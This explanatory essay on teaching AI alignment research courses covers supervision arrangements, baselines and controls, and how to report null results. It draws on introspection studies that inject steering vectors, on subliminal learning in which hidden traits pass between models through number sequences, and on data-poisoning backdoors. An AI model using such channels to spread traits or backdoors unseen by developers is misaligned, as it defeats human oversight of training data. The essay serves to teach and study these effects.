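Going from pairs to groups of three saves 120 hours, and going from three to four saves another 60. The actual savings are smaller, because bigger groups produce more work to read and more disagreements to settle. Raschka chose groups of three, partly to have fewer groups and partly because teachers' published impressions favoured that size. Zeng and colleagues allowed up to eight students in a group.

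Students in large groups practise less of the research because they tend to divide the work by what each already does well. The best programmer writes the code and somebody else writes the introduction. This happens in small groups too. *Beyond the Code* (Berrezueta-Guzman, Metaj and Wagner, 2026) studied 46 teams of three in a first-semester programming course at the Technical University of Munich. When instructors questioned the teams about their projects, about 31% struggled with questions that went beyond the part each member had built. In a survey that 38 of the teams answered, 76% found working in threes more demanding than they had expected.

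All members of a team got the same mark for the presentation, which the instructors hoped would make them share the work evenly, but about a third of the teams apparently didn't. A shared mark is a bigger problem in a research project, because a student who never looked at the model's outputs can't tell whether the result is sound and may still have to defend it at a poster session. A supervisor can check by asking each member at a meeting to explain a part that somebody else did, though with eight people this would take more than half an hour.

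The Munich course had the same matching problem as Harvard's. Teams chose their own tutors from a staff of five, often by shared language or nationality, and some tutors ended up with more teams than others. A teacher can avoid this by assigning teams to supervisors in the first week and letting teams ask other supervisors for specific advice.

### Cheaper arrangements

Courses have tried several ways to supervise more students with the same staff. Many of the published accounts date from 2020 and 2021, before students had coding agents (AI programs that write, run and correct code with little help).

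*Several groups on one paper.* Lucic and colleagues chose 10 to 15 papers in advance, each with a public dataset and experiments that run on a single GPU. The teaching assistants ranked the papers by interest and read the ones they would supervise before the course began, which also tested whether the projects were feasible. In the first year, all groups working on the same paper shared a one-hour tutorial with their assistant twice a week. Their questions overlapped a lot, and they found it useful to discuss their work with each other. In the second year the course was online, so the assistants met each group separately for 30 minutes twice a week.

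For the second year's 32 groups, separate meetings took 128 hours over the four weeks. Shared tutorials would have taken 80 hours with 10 papers and 120 with 15, so sharing only saves much time if there are at least three groups per paper. Students didn't seem to mind sharing. Of the 79 students (out of 149) who filled in the first year's evaluation, 77% were satisfied or very satisfied with the supervision. The drawback is that students choose from a short list and can't pursue a question of their own.

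Groups could still produce publishable work this way. In the second year, encouraged by a 5% bonus on their grade, 30 of the 32 groups submitted their reports to an annual challenge for reproducing machine-learning papers, which accepted nine. Two former students also turned their project into a paper at an ICML workshop in 2021. But the staff put far more effort into each group than Harvard's did, and the students had no other courses during those four weeks.

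*Undergraduate Student Research With Low Faculty Cost* (Kutty and Guzdial, 2020) describes a research group of 22 undergraduates supervised by one faculty member at the University of Michigan. The students worked in groups of about three for seven weeks. For the first six weeks they met as a class twice a week, used a template to read and summarise papers, and designed a replication study. The teacher also met each group weekly and set tasks that became more specific each time. An early task might be to choose which results to replicate, and a later one to write the test as pseudocode.

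This supervision takes little time compared with the usual apprenticeship, in which a professor advises a few undergraduates individually, but it isn't especially quick for a class. If the weekly meetings lasted 30 minutes, seven groups would take 21 hours over six weeks, or nearly an hour per student, while Harvard's single round took about nine minutes per student. The sequence of small tasks is the useful part, because the teacher prepares it once and each group arrives with something definite to discuss.

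The evidence consists of two exit surveys, with 19 and 10 responses. Students reported more interest and confidence in research and a clearer idea of what it involves. Nobody measured the quality of the replications. The course carried no credit or grade and the written report was optional, so the teacher probably had few drafts to read. A teacher who wants workshop papers from a course for credit would also have to grade work and read more drafts.

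*Peer review.* Raschka had each student anonymously review the reports and talks of two other groups. With groups of three, every project got five or six reviews, far more than the staff could have written. Students received the rubrics several weeks before the reports were due and earned points for reviewing. The instructors averaged the scores, removed outliers and passed on the constructive comments. Some reviewers were too harsh, for example giving no points for related work because a group had discussed it in the introduction instead of a separate section.

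Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues compared students' marks with instructors' marks in a course where each team built a game and reviewed two other teams' games. The two sets of reviews correlated with the instructors' marks at 0.55 and 0.50, accounting for 25% to 30% of the variation. Students marked 8.3% higher on average. They agreed with the instructors most on things anyone could see while playing the game, and least on the structure and documentation of the code.

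A similar gap seems likely in research projects. Classmates can say where a paper confused them, but they will often miss a flawed measurement for the same reason its authors did. Peer review can therefore improve the writing, and it gives students practice, which is why Stanford grades the reviews. Staff still have to grade the papers and also read the reviews, of which there are 144 with 72 students.

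An outside mentor, from a lab or another department, can provide the research question, judge the work and hold some of the meetings. In Stanford's *Project Proposal*, an assignment for a research course, students list what they will deliver and estimate the hours. They may revise the plan only if their mentor signs off, so the instructor doesn't have to judge each change of direction.

The difficulty is finding enough mentors. MATS (2025), a research training programme in AI alignment, governance and security, had 98 scholars and 57 mentors in summer 2025, or about 1.7 scholars per mentor. At that ratio, Harvard's class would have needed 38 mentors. Class projects need less attention than MATS projects, so one mentor could take two or three groups. Even then, 19 groups would need at least seven busy people to commit to the same few weeks.

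A physics course narrowed the range of projects by giving the whole class one area to work on. *Design and Initial Evaluation of a Photovoltaics-focused Course-based Undergraduate Research Experience* (2026) describes a course on solar cells with 75 to 150 students a semester, an outside science mentor and a national laboratory. In their reports, more than half the students recognised the mentor and the laboratory as collaborators, but they mostly saw the teaching assistants and instructor as course support or authority figures. This suggests that an outside mentor makes the work feel more like research, though it doesn't show that the research was better. A class on alignment could do something similar if one lab offered a question with many parts, such as the same evaluation run on different models. The students would lose most of their freedom to choose, and the mentor might expect to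 be an author, so everyone should agree on authorship at the start.

### How far AI tools replace a supervisor

Lucic and colleagues found that students mainly needed help with programming, so they wanted teaching assistants who were excellent programmers. Coding agents can now give much of that help, so the 38 hours for unblocking students may well be too high for a class that uses them. Staff still have to help with questions such as whether the experiment tests the claim.

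The closest evidence comes from Babar, Davin and Dornburg (2026), in *Generative AI Expands the Intellectual Reach of Course Based Undergraduate Research Experiences*. They followed 18 students in a bioinformatics research course at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte over three semesters. Students could use generative AI whenever they liked. Every team designed its own project instead of taking one of the instructor's topics, and some went beyond the instructor's expertise. Over the semester, students increasingly checked, revised or rejected the AI's output.

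The study has no control group, and two of its three authors had taught or taken the course. The 18 participants were about 82% of those enrolled, so the course had around seven students a semester. The students who learned to question the AI therefore also had an instructor with time for each of them, and larger classes may not get the same result. A project outside the instructor's expertise is also harder to supervise and grade.

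*From Real-World Projects to Research-Oriented Learning* (2026) offers similar evidence from a master's course in software engineering that moved to research projects. The students liked the autonomy but asked for clearer research questions, more orientation at the beginning and targeted help with research tasks. The paper concludes that more autonomy does not reduce the need for teachers to be present. It recommends introductory sessions and feedback partway through, which Harvard's calendar had little room for.

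Some developers are building AI mentors for this purpose. *METIS* (Kumar, Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an assistant meant to take undergraduates from an idea to a paper, with literature search and checks on method. On 90 prompts, language model judges preferred its answers to Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 71% of comparisons and to GPT-5's in only 54%. The assistant sometimes made shallow use of source documents or misjudged which stage a project had reached. No real students took part, so the tests give little evidence of whether a group with such a mentor would write a better paper.

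AI feedback on drafts is probably ready for some uses. *PaperMentor* (2026) describes a tool that comments on a paper without rewriting it, so that students make the revisions themselves. The paper cites several studies in which language models reviewing papers focused more on surface summaries than on weaknesses in method, and gave scores that matched human scores poorly. It also mentions a newer system whose makers claim near-human agreement. Until somebody tests these tools on class projects, it seems reasonable to let students use them for structure and wording before the draft goes to a supervisor. The supervisor can then spend their time on the comparison, the controls and a sample of the raw outputs.

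## Testing the result against baselines and controls

Language models answer almost any question fluently, so an experiment on one nearly always produces a number. To interpret it, a group has to compare it with the results of other runs, and most alignment claims need the same few comparisons.

### The comparisons most projects need

The chance level is often higher than it looks, because some answers are more common than others. If 80% of the prompts in a test set are harmless, a classifier that labels everything harmless is right 80% of the time. A group that scores 82% has barely beaten that classifier, but will conclude that it has built a good detector if it compares its score with a coin flip.

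The group also needs to run the same test on the model before changing it. Suppose the group retrains a model on insecure code, and the retrained model gives deceptive answers to 12% of questions. If the original model does so 11% of the time, the retraining had little effect. Without testing the original model, the group would attribute the deceptive answers to the retraining.

A placebo is a change of the same size without the part that is supposed to matter. For retraining, it could be the same number of examples on an unrelated, harmless topic, and for a prompt, a paragraph of the same length about something else. If the method adds a list of numbers to the model's internal state, the placebo adds a random list with the same overall magnitude. Without a placebo, a group may conclude that the content of its change caused an effect that any change of that size would have produced.

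The simplest baseline is often a one-line prompt or a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. A group that skips this comparison may conclude that a task needs an elaborate method when a one-line prompt would do.

Every method also needs the same tuning effort. Suppose a method names the right concept 10% of the time whatever its settings, and a group tries 40 settings on ten concepts each. If the settings behave independently, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them scores 30% or more. If the group compares that best score with a rival method that it ran once at default settings, it will conclude that its own method is better, when that method only had more tries. The group should give each method the same number of tries, choose the settings on one set of examples and report the score on another.

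A group should repeat its runs with different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the training data. With one run per method, a group can mistake a lucky seed for a better method. Near the threshold in the Harvard poisoning project, for example, comparing two single runs could have supported either conclusion. If the model is set to always choose the top-scoring word, rerunning the test gives the same answers, so the group needs new prompts to get variation.

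### A linear probe that beat two language models

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested a simple baseline against results that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection, a model's ability to observe its own internal states. One of these results came from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who studied conflicts between what a model learned in training and what its prompt claims, such as a prompt saying that the capital of France is Rome. They computed from the model's internal state how strongly it held each belief and sorted the scores into three levels. They then showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the level for new cases.

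Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a linear probe that received only the model's input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The probe had no indication that there was a conflict.

| Model | Belief | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Learned in training | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Claimed in the prompt | 42% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Learned in training | 46% | 50% |
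| Llama 3 70B | Claimed in the prompt | 54% | 55% |

The probe was clearly better on Gemma and roughly level with Llama on the last row, where scores varied by several points between runs. Singh and colleagues suspect that the names reveal the answer because models hold firmer beliefs about common names than about rare ones.

The probe could train on up to 450 examples, while the model had 30 in its prompt. This imbalance would seriously weaken a claim that probes are better predictors, but it matters less for showing that the task doesn't require introspection. The probe has no access to the model's later processing, so it can't be introspecting, yet it succeeds at the task. In another experiment, the probe and Llama 3.1 8B had the same number of examples, and the probe again matched or beat the model.

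### Steering vectors and logits

One group in the Harvard course worked on a related claim about introspection. Its paper is a useful example for teachers because the students published it twice, adding a control in the second version. The experiment uses steering vectors and logits.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, its *activations*. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. To make a steering vector for "betrayal", the students recorded the activations for 20 sentences about betrayal and 20 contrasting ones, such as "My friend kept my secret safe", averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting list of numbers to the activations while the model works on something else pushes its output towards betrayal:

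h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activations at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector scaled to length one, and α is the steering strength.

A *logit* is the score that a model gives to each possible next token before it picks one. The difference between two logits determines the odds between the two tokens:

P(YES) / P(NO) = e^(L_YES − L_NO)

If the difference between the YES and NO logits is zero, the two answers are equally likely, and each extra unit in favour of YES multiplies the odds of YES by about 2.7. Researchers can therefore measure a push towards YES even when the model still answers NO.

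### Anthropic's claim and the students' first version

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tests for introspection using *concept injection*, which means adding a known steering vector to a model's activations in an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To succeed, a model had to report a thought and name the right concept before writing anything that gave the concept away. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials with no injection, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect a thought.

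The result matters for safety because overseers might one day ask models to report their own internal states, such as whether they are following a harmful plan, and the students wanted to know how far to trust such reports. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) posted the first version of *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* on 13 December, ten days after the course's deadline. The abstract reports that Llama 3.1 8B named the injected concept 20% of the time, "exactly matching" Anthropic's number, and concludes that introspection isn't limited to very large models. It adds that performance collapsed when the students changed the task slightly, but that the model could classify the strength of an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with up to 70% accuracy, against 25% by chance.

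The paper's own results support the abstract less well than these numbers suggest. The 20% is the best score from a search over layers, strengths and two ways of computing the vector, and the average over all settings was 3.3%. Anthropic also reported its best setting, but it tested 50 concepts. The students' revised version lists ten. If the first version used the same ten, the model named two of them, and one more or fewer would have given 30% or 10%, so the exact match is probably a coincidence.

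The students compared the 70% score with the wrong chance level, 25%. The 70% comes from a single setting with the strength fixed at 9, where "moderate" is always the correct answer. A model that said "moderate" 70% of the time at every strength would score 70% there without detecting anything. The average score over all settings was 18.3%, which is below 25%, though incoherent answers may have lowered it. A proper test would compare how often the model said "moderate" at strength 9 with how often it said so at other strengths.

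The multiple-choice results were another warning sign. When the students listed ten concepts and asked which one was influencing the model, it chose correctly 18% of the time at its best setting, against 10% by chance. A model that could name the concept unprompted should be able to pick it from a list more easily.

### The control question

The March 2026 revision starts with a simpler test. The students injected a concept while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought, and compared the logits for YES and NO. On its own, the result looked like a success, with a detection rate of 97.3% for an injection at layer 0 with strength 5. This figure is adjusted for the model's preference for NO. Before any injection, the YES logit was 3.96 lower than the NO logit.

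They then repeated the injections but asked the model something unrelated whose correct answer is no, such as "Is the Earth flat?" or "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Injection raised the YES–NO difference by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the control questions. In other words, it multiplied the odds of YES by about 24 when the question was about injected thoughts and by about 25 when it wasn't. The effect of injection on detection alone is the first shift minus the second:

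3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03

The students compared the two shifts at 40 combinations of layer and strength and found a correlation of 0.999. The shifts were also nearly equal in size, which the argument requires. If injection had always moved the detection question twice as far as the control, the correlation would still be close to 1, but there would be a difference to explain. Instead, a setting that made the model more likely to report a thought shifted it about as far toward agreeing that the Earth is flat.

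A push towards YES on every question explains all of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success at detecting injections when asked a yes-or-no question, so that success is not evidence that the model detects them. The model might still register the injection internally, but its answer doesn't show this.

Injection can also produce correct names without introspection. In the first version's naming test, the students don't appear to have switched off the steering vector while the model wrote its answer. Once a general push towards YES has made the model say that it detects a thought, it has to name the thought, and the vector for "satellites" makes words about satellites more likely.

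### Tasks that a push towards YES can't solve

The revision replaces the yes-or-no question with two tasks in which the answer is always a sentence number. In the first, the students inject a concept into one of the ten sentences the model reads, and the model has to say which. It was correct 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In the second, the students inject a concept into two sentences at different strengths and ask which injection is stronger. The model was correct 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

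A push towards YES can't help with either task. The students started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so it only had to complete the number. A preference for a certain number doesn't help either, as long as the target moves between positions. A model that always said "sentence 3" would score 10%.

Both results hold only for injections in the first few layers. When the students injected at layers 11 to 20 in the localisation task, accuracy fell to chance or below. To explain this, they looked at the attention heads, which move information between tokens, after an injection at layer 2. All 32 heads in layer 3 pointed to the correct one of five sentences. The model then took many more layers to turn this information into an answer, while the disturbance itself faded. They suggest that a later injection leaves too few layers to produce the answer.

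The students conclude that the model has a partial form of introspection that relies on the same mechanisms it uses to process ordinary text. This claim is much narrower than the one in their first abstract, and they have better evidence for it.

### Other tests of the same problem

Godet, who was new to this kind of research, had reported the general push towards YES before the students found it, in *Introspection or confusion?* (2025). He injected a vector into Mistral Small (22 billion parameters) and into smaller Qwen and Llama models. The models began to answer YES when asked whether they detected a thought, but also when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. Random vectors had a similar effect. The students might have found the control they needed if they had searched online forums for objections to Anthropic's paper before their deadline.

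*Introspection or entropy?* (2026), which credits the students' design, extends the test to 14 open models, 50 concepts, seven layer positions and five strengths. On average, injection shifted answers to the detection question by 0.013 logits more than answers to the control questions, a difference that isn't distinguishable from zero. But this difference varied widely between models, from 4.14 logits for Qwen 1.7B to −2.79 for OLMo 7B. The near-perfect match the students found in Llama 3.1 8B therefore doesn't hold for every small model.

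The post attributes the shifts to a loss of confidence. Injection tends to shrink the gap between YES and NO, so a model that firmly answers NO moves towards YES, and one that firmly answers YES often moves towards NO. If that is right, a control question should start with about the same preference for NO as the detection question, since a firmer NO can shift further. The post also reports that models were no more likely to detect "oceans" when the researcher had injected "oceans" than when he had injected an unrelated concept.

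In Anthropic's paper, Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated control questions and found no increase in the number of yes answers. But counting answers can hide a shift that logits would show. Suppose the YES–NO logit difference starts at −2 for one question and −10 for another, and injection adds 3 to both. The chance of YES on the first question rises from 12% to 73%, while on the second it is still only about 0.1%. Godet also notes that the paper doesn't include the data from its control questions. However, Lindsey found that random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors on Claude. They had to be several times larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the logit test on Claude, so the students' result doesn't settle what Claude can do.

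The best evidence on larger open models comes from Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They tested 821 concepts on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B and found little sign that injections made the models more likely to say YES in general. They then asked questions that sounded more like the experiment. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At the other layers, it claimed to detect its own injections more often than it agreed with any of the false claims, so they think some of the effect is real.

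A control question about the shape of the Earth can miss a bias that appears only when the question resembles the experiment. This matters little for the students' first claim, which failed even that easier control. A group whose result passes the easy control should then test it with a question closer to the original.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that models could detect that something was unusual without identifying it. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped steering before the model began its answer, it named the right concept far less often, which is consistent with the vector having supplied the word.

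Negative results can also depend on the choice of settings. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* (2026) reports no successes in 400 trials with two concepts. Its author searched layers 70 to 100 of 126 because Anthropic's best layer was about two thirds of the way through Claude. Lederman and Mahowald tested the same Llama model and found that it named the right concept in 13% of coherent answers at layer 30, where it did best, but in less than 1% at layer 80. The null result may therefore come from searching the wrong layers, though the author also lists other possible causes, including his use of a compressed version of the model.

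*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a positive result from a design with tighter controls. The researchers injected a concept into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then switched the steering off before asking about it. They also used control questions. According to the abstract, when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in such models, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. One of the researchers argued in a comment on *Introspection or entropy?* that its experiments left the steering on while the models answered, which adds noise and makes it impossible to tell whether a model recognizes the concept or the vector is just making it say the word. This criticism also applies to the naming test in the students' first version. Lederman and Mahowald aren't fully persuaded by the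 *Latent Introspection* design, because the earlier injection may still make the concept's name more likely when the model answers.

### Objections to the localisation result

The 88% could also have another explanation, which is that an injection might mark its sentence as the right answer to any question. A reader raised this possibility about *Introspection via localization* (2025), a similar test with five sentences that Godet posted on 28 December, between the students' two versions. Godet replied that he injected each vector into all five sentences in turn, so a preference for one number would give low accuracy. But another reader pointed out that the objection was about the sentence, not its number. To test it, a group can inject a concept into one sentence and ask the model something else, such as which sentence is the most abstract. If the model still picks the injected sentence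 about as often, the original score is little evidence of introspection.

Singh and colleagues raise a related objection to Anthropic's design. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated internal state and no manipulation, neither model could reliably tell the two manipulations apart. The models seem to detect that something is odd, which they could do without observing their own activations.

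Singh and colleagues didn't test the students' tasks, but the same explanation could apply to them. An injection at layer 0 changes the numbers that represent the words almost as soon as the model reads them, so the model may just be picking the strangest sentence. The students could check this by adding a second target, an oddly worded sentence with no injection. If the model can't distinguish the two, it is detecting oddness. The 88% is good evidence that information about an early injection reaches the model's answer, but weak evidence for what most people mean by introspection.

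### Making students plan their controls

Running the students' control question means changing one sentence in the prompt, and it needs no retraining. A supervisor could have suggested it at the first meeting, and the students might have had the result within a day. The simplest way to make this happen in every group is to require a table of baselines in the proposal, which would also supply the comparison that Princeton's template leaves out. For the introspection project, it might look like this:

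| Comparison | What the group runs | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The score of a model that always gives its favourite answer | The observed score is no higher |
| No intervention | The detection question with the strength set to zero | The model says YES about as often |
| Placebo | A random vector of the same length | YES becomes more likely by the same amount |
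| Control question | The same injection, with an unrelated question whose answer is no | YES becomes more likely by the same amount |
| Simplest rival | An oddly worded sentence with no injection | The model picks it as often as the injected one |
| Equal tuning | Layer and strength chosen on some concepts, tested on others | The score falls to chance on the new concepts |
| Repeated runs | New sentences, in a new random order | The score changes by more than the claimed effect |

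Most of these runs reuse the group's existing script, so the table takes some thought but little computing. A group on a four-week schedule could do the first four during its pilot. Few projects need every row, but a group that leaves one out should explain why in a sentence. The supervisor can check the table at the meeting after the pilot, while there is still time to change the experiment.

The final report should name the most plausible rival explanation and show how the group tested it. The explanation has to be specific enough to predict a number. For example, if injection pushes every answer towards YES, answers to the control question should shift as much as answers to the detection question, and a single run can show whether they do. A teacher shouldn't accept "there may be confounding factors", because it makes no prediction that the group can test.

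Students will be tempted to choose a rival explanation that they know they can rule out, so another group could choose it after reading the proposal. Marks should depend on how well students run the test, so that they don't lose marks if the rival explanation turns out to be right.

A teacher could also use the two versions of the students' paper as an exercise. The class reads the first version, spends twenty minutes writing down the run most likely to undermine its claim, and then reads the revision. Some students will suggest larger models or more concepts, which would have made the 20% more precise without showing what caused it.

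## Reporting null and negative results

Many term projects don't find the effect the students hoped for, even when the controls are good. A group often has about three weeks to reproduce a published result that researchers obtained at the best of many settings, on a larger model or with more runs. It still has to hand in a paper, and what it can claim depends on why the effect didn't appear.

### Why an effect fails to appear

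A null result may mean that the code or set-up failed, that the experiment was too small to show the effect, or that the effect is absent under the conditions tested. All three produce two numbers that are about equal, so the group needs further checks to find the cause.

The group reproduces a known effect with the same code to rule out a broken set-up. For example, before reporting that a model always mentions complex hints, a group can check that its script finds the published gap for simple wrong hints. If it doesn't, the result for complex hints can't be trusted. If there is no known effect to reproduce, the group can plant one by replacing 20 of 100 model answers with handwritten examples of the behaviour and checking that the scoring code reports about 20%. Planting an effect tests only the scoring, so it won't catch a bug in the training or the prompts.

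Before the main run, the group needs to decide how small an effect would still matter. Once the known effect appears, the group calculates a confidence interval for the effect it was looking for.

| Explanation | What the checks show | What the report may claim |
|---|---|---|
| The code or set-up failed | The same code doesn't reproduce a known effect | The group couldn't get the set-up to work, and where it got stuck |
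| The experiment was too small | The known effect appears, but the interval still includes an effect that would matter | The range of effects the data allow, and how many trials would narrow it |
| The effect is absent under the conditions tested | The known effect appears, and the interval excludes any effect that would matter | No effect above a stated size, for the model, data and settings tested |

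### How many trials a null result needs

Suppose a group gives a model 50 chances to deceive a user and it never does. If the true rate of deception is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time solves the equation

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model never deceives in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of deception is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 50 trials the bound is 6%, so a project group can write that the rate is probably below 6%, but not that the model doesn't deceive. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 trials with no deception.

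Comparing two conditions takes more trials. The number needed depends on the *power* the group wants, which is the chance that the experiment detects the effect if it is real. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of trials in each condition is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. To tell 20% from 10%, this gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 per condition. To tell 15% from 10%, it gives about 680. With only 50 trials per condition, a group would have a 29% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, so it would usually miss a doubling of the behaviour.

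After the experiment, a confidence interval shows which effect sizes are compatible with the results. If a group with 50 trials per condition sees rates of 10% and 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 points lower to 24 points higher. If a group with 200 trials per condition sees 10% and 11%, the interval runs from about 5 points lower to 7 points higher. The second group can report that a doubling is unlikely, though a rise of a few points remains possible.

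These bounds assume independent trials. A thousand answers from one retrained model are a thousand trials of that model but only one trial of the training method. If a group trains five copies on poisoned data and none of them acquires a backdoor, the true success rate of the attack could still be as high as 45%. (The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few trials, so the group has to solve the equation exactly.) When an experiment only changes the prompt, 200 trials are easy to run, so a small sample is hard to excuse.

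### Subliminal learning

One of the Harvard projects studied an effect that appears and disappears with small changes in the set-up. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a "student" model came to prefer owls after training on sequences of numbers written by a "teacher" model that preferred owls. Misaligned behaviour could spread between models in the same way, and a developer who read the training data would see only numbers.

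*Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, the Harvard group's poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, sums up several results in its abstract by calling the phenomenon "fragile". In one test, prompting a model to love a number associated with an animal raised the probability that it named that animal as its favourite from 1% to 93%. When the number was written in Roman, Chinese or Thai numerals, the probability was 75%, 71% and 34% respectively. The effect depends on how the number is written, but even with Thai numerals the probability is far above 1%, which a reader could not learn from the word "fragile".

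The poster also reports a null result. The students tried to detect the hidden trait by measuring how far the teacher's numbers shifted the model's activations towards a persona vector for liking dolphins. The shifts had the same distribution for dolphin numbers as for neutral numbers. But dolphins may be a poor test case. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer for dolphins in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, while several other animals transferred well. If the students' dolphin numbers didn't pass on the trait either, there was little to detect. Testing the detector on numbers that do transfer a preference would show whether it fails.

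The same paper shows how easily a careful group could get a null here. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains two small matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The *rank* r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, but a preference for eagles transferred weakly at rank 8 and strongly at rank 64. A group that chose eagles and copied the original settings could have wrongly concluded that the preference doesn't transfer, even with working code and thousands of answers.

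The system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message, also matters. Nief and colleagues trained a student model at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. When they tested it without a system prompt, 12.9% did.

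Nief and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, so they called the effect an artifact. That negative result holds for students trained on 10,000 examples. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a test with 100,000 number sequences on a different model, which handles both images and text. The trait still transferred at rank 256, and students fully fine-tuned on numbers from a cat-loving teacher generated cats more often than the original model. Further experiments on Qwen2.5-7B produced the effect at every rank, and with full fine-tuning, once the researchers tuned the learning rate for each rank and used much more data. Nief and colleagues' null result was real under their conditions, but calling the effect an artifact was too broad a conclusion.

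The choice of measurement may explain some of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues counted how many sampled answers mentioned the animal, whereas the image-and-text study also measured the log-probability of the answer. At rank 256, the log-probability rose by 3.42 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 30. An answer that started at 0.01% would rise to about 0.3% and would still most likely not appear in 50 samples. A group with few trials should record probabilities when it can access them.

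When null results go unpublished, other students can waste time repeating the experiments. In the LessWrong discussion of *Subliminal Learning*, the researchers mentioned that they couldn't transmit wealth-seeking behaviour from a teacher model to a student model. A group that hadn't read the comments could spend a term on the same experiment.

A failed search for a mechanism justifies even weaker conclusions. *Was it owl a dream* describes an attempt to confirm that the effect comes from "entangled tokens", numbers whose probability rises together with the animal's. The writer examined the model's predictions at each layer and found that the scores for the animal rose while those for the numbers stayed constant. He "came to suspect" that entanglement isn't the cause, which is about the strongest conclusion that one negative result from one tool can support.

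### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* proposes using these vectors to monitor and control a model's personality, and says that researchers can in principle extract one for any trait from its definition. The main pattern in the Harvard project on these vectors was that training on one trait affected similar traits more than dissimilar ones, but the project also reported "surprising inconsistencies" in this pattern.

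An inconsistent result can be a real exception or noise. *Are Personas All You Need?* mainly used one Qwen model with four billion parameters, according to the students' code repository. Each trait had 20 evaluation questions, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. If the scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, the average over 20 questions has a standard error of 6.7 points, and the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of 9.5 points. A gap of 15 points could then easily be chance. Sampling more answers to the same questions would help only partly, because another set of 20 questions might give a different average.

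The group could check by retraining the models with a new random seed and testing them on new questions. If the same pairs of traits broke the pattern again, the exceptions would be real. The students could then say that similarity is an incomplete guide to these effects in this model, but not that persona vectors fail in larger models or for other purposes, such as steering a model while it writes.

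*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model has adopted. If fine-tuning also shifts the persona, vectors taken from the original model would describe the retrained one less well, which could explain the exceptions. Extracting the vectors again after training would test this.

### The failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

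The attempt to reproduce Anthropic's introspection result on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials. By the 3/n rule, that puts the average success rate below about 0.75%. But the trials covered two concepts, five injection strengths and two versions of the prompt, so there were only 20 for each combination. For any single combination, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Anthropic's 20% came from its best setting, so it shouldn't be compared with an average over many settings.

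The set-up partly worked. Strong injections made the model repeat words related to the concept until its text became nonsense, so the vectors were affecting it. But the experiments did not test whether the same code could reproduce a known success. Lederman and Mahowald's result at layer 30 of the same model could now serve as that test.

The result is good evidence that the model, at least in the compressed version tested, rarely names these two concepts after an injection at layers 70 to 100. It doesn't show that the model can't do so elsewhere. It also gives little support to the author's conclusion, which he called weakly held, that introspection comes from the way Anthropic trains its models. He listed other possible causes of the null result, and students could do the same.

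### Grading a null result

Students will report null results honestly only if they don't lose marks for it. Teachers often say they won't penalise null results, but their marking schemes may still do so. *Rubrik (100 points) for Final Report*, a course's marking scheme, tells students that it is "totally fine" if their results are negative and not significant, but it also gives 10 points for novelty, including whether the work is publishable, and 10 for how strong the result is. A marker could read "strong" as "well supported", but a student facing a deadline with a null result will probably read it as "large".

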